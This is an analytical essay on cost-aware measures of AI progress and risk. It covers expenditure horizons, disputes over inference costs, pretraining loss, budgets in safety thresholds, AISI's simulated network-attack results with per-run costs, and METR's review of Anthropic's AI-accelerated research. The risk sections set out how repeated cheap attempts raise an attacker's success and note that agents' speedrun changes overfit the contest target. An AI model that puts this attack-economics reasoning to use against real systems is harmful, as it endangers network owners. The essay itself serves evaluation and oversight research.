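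Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, and METR thinks its harness wasted money on them. A cheaper harness wouldn't necessarily change the horizon much, because the agents made most of their progress early and then nearly stopped improving. If an agent's curve is flat at 1.3%, the human line crosses it at about $3,300 however quickly the agent reached that level.

### Gains that disappeared on re-checking

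Training times vary a little from run to run, so luck can inflate an agent's best result, just as it can inflate a model's place on a Pareto frontier. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program. Even if they were all equally fast, the best would look about three standard deviations faster than average.

METR therefore reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had appeared to make progress in the original records, but their final programs were no faster than the starting point. The other four models kept some of their gains, with horizons from $600 to $3,300.

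METR then asked the person who maintains the speedrun which changes were good enough to accept. Those changes accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's measured speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some rejected changes were fitted too closely to the contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the network once the model was very close to the required score. The published horizons are not adjusted for this review. At $2,500 per 1% speedup, the acceptable part of Opus 4.8's work was worth about $2,250, well below the $10,000 limit on its run.

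The horizon also depends heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human estimate changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest estimate GPT-5.5 moves ahead. The $14,400 figure also depends on extending the curve past the $10,000 limit. METR argues that the improvement at the crossing point is steadier than the dollar figure. This holds between the last two rows, where the improvement for Opus 4.8 goes from 1.3% to 1.4%, but at $1,000 it is only 0.12%. A claim based on an expenditure horizon should therefore include the assumed human rate.

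The expenditure horizon also differs from the amount of money an agent saves. Suppose an agent achieves a 1% improvement for $1,000 and then gets stuck. A person would charge $2,500 for the same improvement, so the horizon is $2,500. Stopping the agent at $1,000 saves $1,500, but letting it run until it has spent $2,500 saves nothing. METR describes the amount saved as a better measure of an agent's economic value, but prefers the horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate.

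### When the curves no longer cross

An expenditure horizon exists only if the agent starts ahead and people catch up as budgets grow. If a model does better at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon is undefined. METR notes that if this happened across the leading edge of AI research, it would count as automated research under many definitions. It suggests reporting the agent's own cost per 1% instead. If people need $2,500 and an agent needs $500, the agent is five times cheaper, and that ratio is still useful when the curves no longer cross.

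A model's time horizon can keep growing only while we can measure or estimate how long the tasks take people, and the longest tasks already depend on estimates. Once a model passes more than half of the longest tasks available, its 50% horizon is an extrapolation. Tasks that no person can do can't extend the measure, because they have no human completion time.

Both measures also compare a person working alone with a model working alone, although many people would use the model to help them. If they used it only where it saved time or money, people with AI should do at least as well as either alone, but in practice they may not. METR cites a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. Those tools are now old, and METR thinks a new experiment of this kind would be very informative but difficult to organise.

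The speedrun shows that comparing agents and experts as rivals can miss what an expert could do with an agent. The speedrun's maintainer thought most of the agents' changes were "fiddling with knobs", but considered GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data the best idea among them. The agent found it by studying its own timing records. An expert who let an agent search for such ideas, kept the good ones and discarded the brittle ones could get more from it than you would expect from its $2,300 horizon.

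## Judging claims about the pace of progress

Suppose model B comes out a year after model A. With a budget of $100 per task, A scores 62% and B scores 85%. At $10 both score 60%, and at $1 A scores 50% and B scores 30%. Someone comparing the two models could therefore claim fast progress, no progress or decline, depending on the budget. Even so, buyers with $1 to spend would be no worse off, because they could keep using A.

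Real measures of pace disagree too. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI found that the best score on it grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before, while growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% from October 2024. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four metrics it checked. A single straight line best fit the fourth, which was built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent training hasn't focused on work under such tight limits.

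The answer also depends on whose models are on the chart. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, splits the Epoch index by developer. OpenAI's best scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, a speed-up that also features in METR's assessment of Anthropic. On nostalgebraist's reading, each company sped up once, perhaps for the same reason, and the industry as a whole isn't moving at four times its old rate. A reader might conclude that it is by counting the industry's speed-up in 2024 and Anthropic's in 2025 as two successive doublings.

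### Ord's hourly costs

None of these trends takes account of money. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked how much of the growth in METR's time horizons developers had bought by spending more on each task. Ord's measure is

hourly cost = spending needed to reach a time horizon / length of that horizon.

The hourly cost is the AI spending on a task divided by the hours a person would take to do it, the same hours used to measure the horizon. If horizons and spending per task both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same, and AI remains as affordable as before compared with a person. If spending grows ninefold instead, the hourly cost triples, and the headline trend shows what is possible at any price rather than what anyone would pay for.

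METR couldn't supply the costs because it runs each model until the results stop improving, and sometimes far beyond that point, so its total spending is a poor guide to the cost of reaching the result. Ord instead used a chart from METR's page on GPT-5, which plots the horizon each model reaches against its budget per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1.

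Ord marked two points on each model's curve. The "sweet spot" is where the hourly cost is lowest. The "saturation point" comes later, where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord accepts that the definition of the saturation point is somewhat arbitrary, but this point is closer to what METR's headline figures measure. The table gives the hourly costs Ord read off the chart.

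| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | $120 | About the same |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 (start of plateau) |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute horizon) | $120 (2-hour horizon) |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (1.5-hour horizon) |

A person costs roughly eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, but the models' costs rise much faster with task length. GPT-5 needed about $10 to reach a 45-minute horizon and about $240 to reach two hours, which is roughly 25 times the money for less than three times the horizon. At its full horizon, o3 cost almost three times as much per hour as a human engineer and failed half the time.

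Among the models on the chart, longer horizons went with higher hourly costs at both marked points. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, that rising spending partly drives METR's trend, and that practical use will lag further and further behind that trend.

Ord acknowledged that the chart covers only a few models and doesn't plot hourly cost against release date, so the claim about change over time rests on a comparison between models. He also noted that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of the older, expensive o1. If the true prices were a fifth as high, o3's $350 would become $70 and GPT-5's $120 would become $24, both well below the engineer's rate. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, still links longer horizons to greater token use, but OpenAI's models stand out less.

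### The reply's cost ratios

The title of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* states the opposite view. A longer reply to Ord tests it with METR's records of individual runs. For each model, the reply takes the tasks whose length is within about a quarter of the model's 50% horizon, keeps the runs that succeeded, and calculates

cost ratio = model's spending on the task / human cost of the same task.

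The median ratio of model cost to human cost was about 3% for current leading models, or $3.60 per hour of human work at Ord's rate of $120 an hour. The ratio had not risen from one leading model to the next as time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Total spending per task rose, but only about as fast as the human cost of the longer tasks.

The reply also asks how fast horizons would have grown if users had refused to spend more than a set fraction of the human cost. It fits one curve to the chance that a model passes a task of a given length, and another to the chance that a pass is affordable. The affordable horizon is the longest task for which

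chance of passing × chance that a pass is affordable ≥ 50%.

If a model passes 70% of two-hour tasks and 80% of those passes are under the cost limit, it scores 56%, so two hours is within its affordable horizon. If only 60% of the passes were under the limit, it would score 42% and its affordable horizon would be shorter than two hours.

The reply tested several cost limits, from a quarter of human cost down to one thirty-second, which is $3.75 per hour of human work at Ord's rate. With any of these limits, or none, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, or grew 12-fold to 16-fold a year. A limit shortens the horizon a little but barely changes how fast it grows. The strictest limit excludes some models, so its trend is based on fewer data points, from models that happened to be cheap.

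### Where the two calculations part

| | Ord | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A chart of a few models, with OpenAI's newer prices estimated from o1 | Token counts for each run, more and newer models, and market prices |
| Spending counted | The most that any run may spend | What successful runs did spend |
| Divided by | The horizon reached with that budget | The human cost of the same task |
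| Point on the curve | Sweet spot and saturation point | Tasks near the model's full 50% horizon |
| Finding | Hourly cost rises with the horizon | About 3% of human cost, with no rise |

The second row matters most for the method. METR fits a model's horizon to its results on tasks of every length, so successes on eight-hour tasks can raise the fitted horizon even when that horizon is only two hours. Suppose an agent typically spends $2 on a successful two-hour task but needs $40 for each of its few successes on eight-hour tasks. With a limit of $5, those long successes count as failures and the fitted horizon falls below two hours. The horizon reaches two hours only with the $40 limit, so Ord's method gives an hourly cost of $20, although the agent typically spent $1 an hour on the two-hour tasks it completed.

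GPT-5's figures show roughly how much each cause contributes. Ord's figures imply a budget of about $240 for a two-hour horizon. The reply's chart, which uses market prices and METR's later data, puts the budget at about $10. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. The newer data therefore account for a difference of about 24 times, and counting the budget limit instead of actual spending accounts for a further factor of about eight. Across models, the reply estimates that counting the limit overstates hourly costs by between 9 and 64 times. Because the error varies so much between models, it could easily create or hide a trend.

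The reply's figure is biased in the other direction because it counts only successful runs. A model may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for it, and anyone who delegates a task near the 50% horizon also pays for the failures. With one failure for each success, a ratio of 3% becomes 6% if failures cost the same as successes, and 33% if each failure costs ten times as much. When the reply included failed runs, the ratios rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive, but hardly changed for most other models. The reply also checked the 80% horizon, where models complete most tasks and leaving out failures matters less, and again found no upward trend.

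The reply's costs are also estimates. The records give only total tokens, so the reply assumes that half were input and half were output. But agents mostly read, so most of their tokens are input. If output costs five times as much as input and nine tokens in ten are input, assuming an equal split more than doubles the estimated cost. The true ratio would then be even lower, though according to the reply, the assumption was reasonable for the few tasks with recorded costs.

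The reply has better evidence about the trend. It uses more models, measures what they cost to run and tests the conclusion in several ways, whereas Ord's pattern depends heavily on two models with doubtful prices. Ord's calculation still supports a narrower claim, that the last part of a model's horizon costs far more than the first. That matters to anyone who must set a spending limit before knowing which tasks will be hard. The reply was written when GPT-5.4 was current, and some developers have since raised their prices, so someone should repeat the calculation with the autumn 2026 models.

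Neither calculation includes the cost of checking the work, so a model that looks cheap on both may still save its user nothing.

### The trend at two token budgets

Ord and the reply disagree about whether spending has inflated the measured pace. A tight token budget can also make progress look slower than it is. AISI earlier estimated that the leading models' time horizons on short cybersecurity tasks, at an 80% success rate, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It gave the models 2.5 million tokens per task. When AISI then fitted the trend for models released over the past year, it was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

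If we apply that difference to the 4.7-month figure, the doubling time at the larger budget would be about 2.9 months. Horizons would then grow about 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold, and after two years they would be about eight times as long on the faster trend as on the slower one. This is only an illustration, because the two estimates cover slightly different periods.

The larger budget raises the estimated horizon and also makes it grow faster over time, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For current frontier models, it raises the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. If an older model could manage one-hour tasks at either budget, progress since then would be about twofold with the small budget and fourteenfold with the large one.

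AISI compared old and new models under the same limit, so this result doesn't mean that rising spending created the faster trend. The larger budget is also affordable. AISI's most expensive run at 50 million tokens cost less than $60, which is under 3% of the cost of 14 hours of human work at METR's rate of $150 an hour. AISI and METR used different tasks and models, so the match with the reply's 3% may be a coincidence, but it supports the same conclusion.

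Changing the budget partway along a trend would be a serious mistake. The AISI model whose horizon rose from 40 minutes at the small budget to 4 hours at the large one is behind the current frontier by a factor of 3 at the small budget and 3.5 at the large one. Comparing its 40 minutes at the small budget with the frontier's 14 hours at the large one would show a 21-fold improvement. Evaluators have good reason to raise their limits as models improve, but they should rerun some older models at the new limit before fitting a trend to the results.

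### Cheaper performance, dearer records

Price data give two more answers, which seem to conflict. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combines Epoch AI's benchmark results with archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It multiplies each model's token use by the prices at the time to get the cost of running a whole benchmark.

One study found that a given level of performance became roughly 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both can happen at once. In the study's example, if the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

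These figures don't contradict the flat cost ratio either. A benchmark's questions stay the same from year to year, and so does the cost of paying a person to answer them. If the record-holding model's cost triples, its cost relative to a person triples too. METR's horizon extends to longer tasks as models improve, so the human cost in the comparison grows as well.

The next table shows how much the price of each level of performance fell, and how much more slowly scores improved once Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for price. It covers only models that were on the Pareto frontier of price and score at the time.

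| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% interval | Slowdown at a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 48% |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 15% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 19% |

The programming figures rest on 13 data points, and their interval is wide enough that prices may have risen. The science result is firmer, but the rate of decline varies widely with the score. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest, so both sides of a dispute over whether AI is rapidly getting cheaper could quote a figure in their favor.

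Even the claim that "roughly half of GPQA progress came with higher prices" depends on which rates are compared. Gundlach and colleagues measure progress in log odds per year. Among frontier models, the rate was 1.30 without an adjustment for price and 0.68 with one. At those rates, a model scoring 50% would be followed a year later by one scoring 79% or 66%, respectively. But the rate for record-holders alone was 1.00, and the price-adjusted 0.68 is only about a third slower than that. When Gundlach and colleagues adjusted the record-holders themselves for price, their rate didn't change. This result is weak, because there were only seven record-holders and their prices rose along with their scores, so the effect of price is very hard to isolate.

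A more expensive model may also be larger and better trained, so the slowdown doesn't measure how much extra spending would have improved any one model. It may be more useful to describe the effect of spending less as a delay. On the mathematics benchmark, a $0.10 model did about as well as a $1 model had done three months before.

### What pretraining loss measures

All the measures discussed so far depend on tasks, which become too easy, and on budgets, which someone has to choose. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that we track pretraining loss, which needs neither. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen.

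Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the evaluator looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Doing this for all N tokens in a text gives

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This number is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.69 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 50%, taking the geometric mean.

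Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If one model gave the right token a typical probability of 43%, a model from a year later would give it 44% at the old rate and about 50% at the new one.

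That change is striking, but nobody has a formula for converting loss into useful ability, so a sevenfold change in the slope doesn't mean that models are becoming useful seven times as fast. Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code by rewarding good answers and actions. Loss also doesn't reflect the harness or the test-time compute.

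OpenAI's history shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Judged by loss alone, OpenAI made almost no progress in the years when its models learned to reason at length and work as agents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

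Loss is still worth tracking. Raschka observes that it closely matches the performance people notice in use, and a model that predicts better is a better starting point for later training. Loss is also harder to inflate with retries or a clever harness. But a developer judged only on loss could focus on reinforcement learning instead, and its models would improve without their loss falling.

Comparisons between companies are much less reliable, because loss is an average per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses are 0.70 and 0.56. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss look lower.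 Anthropic published its own curve in December. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, says that only the shapes of the companies' curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units.

OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The 2024 change couldn't by itself explain a bend in 2026, but it could have distorted the earlier slope that Cotra and Denain compare with the recent one. Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code is small.

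*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) also questions that earlier slope. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and quickly applied two years of accumulated research. The recent fall would then be partly OpenAI catching up to where it should have been. If we average the fall over the whole period since GPT-3.5, the recent rate is between three and four times the average, not seven. This doesn't prove gw right, since a real acceleration would also look faster than the long-run average.

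The next few models should help decide between the two explanations. Loss should soon fall more slowly if OpenAI was mainly catching up, but should keep falling steeply after the backlog is used up if research has sped up. OpenAI's chart already includes an unreleased model that predicts better than GPT-6.2 Astra, but Cotra and Denain left it out of their fit, and one more point wouldn't settle the matter. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computation used in training, which would help show how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

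## Judging claims about risk

A company buying a model mostly wants to know how it will perform in ordinary use at an ordinary price, and an average score is a fairly good guide to that. The same score can badly mislead a government deciding whether the model is safe, because the government has to consider the most determined user, who might pay for a thousand attempts and need only one to work.

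Proof also works differently. One successful run is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but one failed run doesn't show that it can't. A score curve that is still rising gives only a minimum for what the model can do, whereas someone who argues that the model is safe needs a maximum, which is much harder to establish. Written out in full, a safety claim looks something like this:

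> [People with stated skills and access], spending up to [budget] over [time], have less than a [probability] chance of getting [harmful result] from [model version and harness, with safeguards on or off].

Without the budget and the probability, nobody can test the claim.

### Repeated cheap attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 2% of attempts, and each attempt costs $50. A buyer would call the model useless for that task. But if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

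1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%,

and all 100 cost $5,000. For a 99% chance, the user would need 228 attempts, or $11,400.

An evaluator could easily miss a 2% success rate, because ten attempts at the same task would all fail 82% of the time. It takes about 150 failures in a row to be reasonably sure that the success rate is below 2%, so a report that the model failed every time is of little use without the number of attempts.

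The 87% figure relies on some generous assumptions. As with the accounting tasks, retries help less when the average includes targets on which the model always fails. If the model has a 4% chance per attempt on half the targets and no chance on the rest, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at a random target is about 49%.

Checking results also adds to the cost. Someone trying to break into a computer can tell when an attempt has worked, but if each result of some other harmful task cost $1,000 to check, the total for the 100 attempts would be $105,000 instead of $5,000.

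Failures can also have consequences. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited money, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

0.02 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 29%.

A real result shows the same contrast between buyers and attackers. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Few buyers would hand work to a tool that fails seven times in ten. But an attacker with a 30% success rate would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, provided nobody on the network reacted to the failures.

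Testers should therefore report both the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once. Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber capabilities, uses both measures in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, though for different sets of tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged a 59% success rate on one set and solved 20 of the 22 challenges in another at least once.

### Putting a budget in the threshold

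Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company will take when a model reaches a set level of them, called a threshold. Brown proposes updating these frameworks to account for realistic use with a lot of computation. In No Priors' podcast interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown says that a model can do much more with $10,000 of computation than with $10, and more again with $10 million, but that most frameworks don't specify which budget testers should use, though some do better than others.

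OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity, called Critical, doesn't specify a budget. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Read literally, the threshold covers a model that needs $10 million to succeed as well as one that needs $100, but a tester who stopped after spending $100 would find only the cheaper one.

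Brown's example is Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini 3 that uses much more computation on each question. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. These scores help a buyer decide whether the extra computation is worth paying for, but they don't show whether it also makes the model better at dangerous tasks.

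One response is to treat such a high-compute mode as a new model that needs its own safety tests. Google treated the previous version of Deep Think as a separate product when it gave it its own model card, a document about a model's limitations and safety (*Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 2025). But testing only the developer's mode would miss what customers can build, because anyone with paid access to an ordinary model can run it many times, have it check its own work and keep the best answer. It seems better to test the ordinary model with widely varying amounts of computation. A new mode would then need further tests only if it used more computation than those tests covered or used it in a new way.

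Brown says evaluators could run GPT-3 until its score stopped rising, because it stopped improving early, but recent models in a good harness can keep improving for weeks on some benchmarks. AISI's tests support this, and AISI also cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark on which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't. Developers now sometimes release models only weeks apart, so a full test could easily outlast the model's time on the market.

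Money limits testing even more. At $10 million per attempt, running AISI's 71 short cyber challenges five times each would cost $3.55 billion. Attempting ten tasks once each would still cost $100 million, and if all ten attempts failed, the model's true success rate could still be about 25%.

Brown therefore suggests testing up to an affordable budget and projecting the rest of the curve. Suppose a model scores 10% at $100, 16% at $1,000 and 22% at $10,000. Adding six points for each tenfold increase gives 40% at $10 million. But the projection covers three tenfold steps and the data cover only two, so the forecast is very sensitive to the slope. At ten points per step, it would be 52%. Brown says little research exists on such projections, and AISI is still developing methods for them. For now, a projection is a good reason to take precautions or run one expensive test, but it is weak evidence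 that a model is safe.

### What a cost of $168 adds to a risk finding

On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported results for Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network so far. Unlike the earlier ones, it has no planted way in. The costs and times in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

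| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successes | No successes |

At $168, almost anyone could afford to repeat AISI's result, though readers given only the success rates could have supposed it would take a government's resources. The main obstacles are therefore the safeguards on the model and the limits on who can use it without them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards for risky cybersecurity requests and restricts a more permissive version to approved security users. OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify a budget, but that hardly matters here because the model succeeds on a very low one.

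Headlines featured the best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a better guide to what one attempt would cost. Some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the network, which, as Thesis9 points out, is a different job from passing the test.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that the model is reliable in this test. A model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect record. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, since AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

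The conditions of the test limit what anyone can conclude about real companies:

| Condition | Effect on a claim about real networks |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Overstates what a member of the public could do with the released model |
| No security team watching | Probably overstates success, and shows nothing about avoiding detection |
| Too much internal access at the start, by mistake | Overstates the ability to break in from outside |
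| Small network with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear: fewer ways in, but less to search |
| No internet access | Probably understates success, because the model couldn't look anything up |

Turning the safeguards off was still the right choice for AISI's question. A government needs to know what happens if someone removes or bypasses the safeguards, and a test with them on couldn't separate the model's ability from the quality of its safeguards. Judging the public version requires a separate test with the safeguards on.

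AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and Thesis9 adds that the institute believes the models can probably do more than it has shown. That is right for Zero Energy itself, but the result may not be a floor for performance against a live network with defenders, where the success rate could be much lower.

AISI also says the result supports OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. This claim seems reasonable for the part of the definition about a new attack on a hardened target, although the mistaken access weakens the evidence somewhat. AISI plans to test the two starting points independently so that it can assess breaking in separately from moving around inside.

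### Would every model look dangerous?

Contrary to a common worry, a large testing budget does not make every model look dangerous. Brown's comparison with GPT-3 is good initial evidence, because even $10 million would have made little difference to what that model could do. Newer models also differ at large budgets. AISI let six models use up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and only Mythos Preview finished it. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, and neither Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any challenge in Irregular's hardest category.

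But AISI's runs cost far less than $10 million, so we can't tell from them whether models would still differ at that budget. We should also ask what else the money could buy. At $150 an hour, $10 million pays for about 67,000 hours of expert work, or more than 30 years of one person's time. If a model needs $10 million to do what a small team could do for the same sum, it adds little to the danger. It adds more if the work is criminal, because experts may refuse, tell someone or get caught.

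The budget specified in a threshold should therefore depend on whom the framework is meant to stop. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the high-budget end of a score curve shows what well-funded groups could achieve, while the low-budget end shows what people with little money could. A framework could set one budget limit for a lone offender and a much higher one for a state, with different precautions for each.

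These limits would need regular review because prices fall. If a given level of performance becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, a capability that costs $10,000 now will cost $1,000 to $2,000 in a year. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was 61% below GPT-6 Astra's.

Publishing the cost next to the result addresses most of the worry. A model that reaches the threshold at $168 calls for a different response from one that reaches it at $10 million, and a pass-or-fail result doesn't show the difference. Whether a developer should release either model is a separate question, and Brown declined to take a side on it.

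### How much has AI sped up Anthropic's research?

Some safety thresholds concern the pace of research rather than performance on a task. If models help build their successors, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than outsiders expect. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration in research. The company acknowledged in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

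According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the true factor could plausibly be above two. By METR's calculation, one leading indicator in the private report pointed to a speed-up of 1.97.

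METR thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "not yet" two. The estimate of 1.97 is strictly below two, but the gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty. The criticism seems fair, because the public wording put the company safely below two when its own estimate couldn't show whether it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

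METR published a wider assessment on the same day, after eleven weeks of work that included access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. Most of the figures rely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and all compare recent progress with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

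| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using private evidence too | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. The result also depends on whether an analysis includes unreleased models. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

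Anthropic's August statement also described only how much AI had sped up its research, whereas METR's headline factor of two covers progress from every cause. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Assuming the causes simply add up, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.8 if the pace has doubled, and 2.6 if it has tripled. METR's estimate therefore doesn't by itself prove the August statement wrong, though the true figure could easily be above two. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

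A much larger number was also available to anyone who wanted one. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if it were exact, it could fit with a doubling overall. Suppose staff's own work takes up 55% of the time needed to build a model, and waiting for training runs takes up the rest. Making the first part 12 times faster gives

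1 / (0.45 + 0.55 / 12) ≈ 2.0.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, in which case publishing the material could increase the risk METR was assessing. Readers can still examine the range of 1.1 to 2.9 for themselves, but because of the redactions they have to take METR's word for narrowing it to about two.

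There are some good reasons to trust METR here. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, and it reported disagreement within its own team. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also criticised the evidence as inadequate, even though it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

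On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Its policy counts both expected and observed acceleration, and the company said it was relying on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, had already concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic seemed to have met the threshold.

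Anthropic's statement therefore leaves the August dispute open, because a company can expect a dramatic acceleration without having seen one yet. The statement is also compatible with METR's view that the risk from the July models was low, since an early warning is meant to come before the danger. Settling whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July would require the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena that evidence. If Congress kept it confidential, someone besides METR could check the conclusion without giving the details to Anthropic's competitors.

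## Checking a report for gaming

The case for Pareto frontiers and cost-adjusted metrics usually runs as follows:

1. People make selective claims by hiding the numbers that don't suit them.
2. To publish a frontier or a cost-adjusted metric, they have to give those numbers.
3. So these ways of reporting make claims harder to game.

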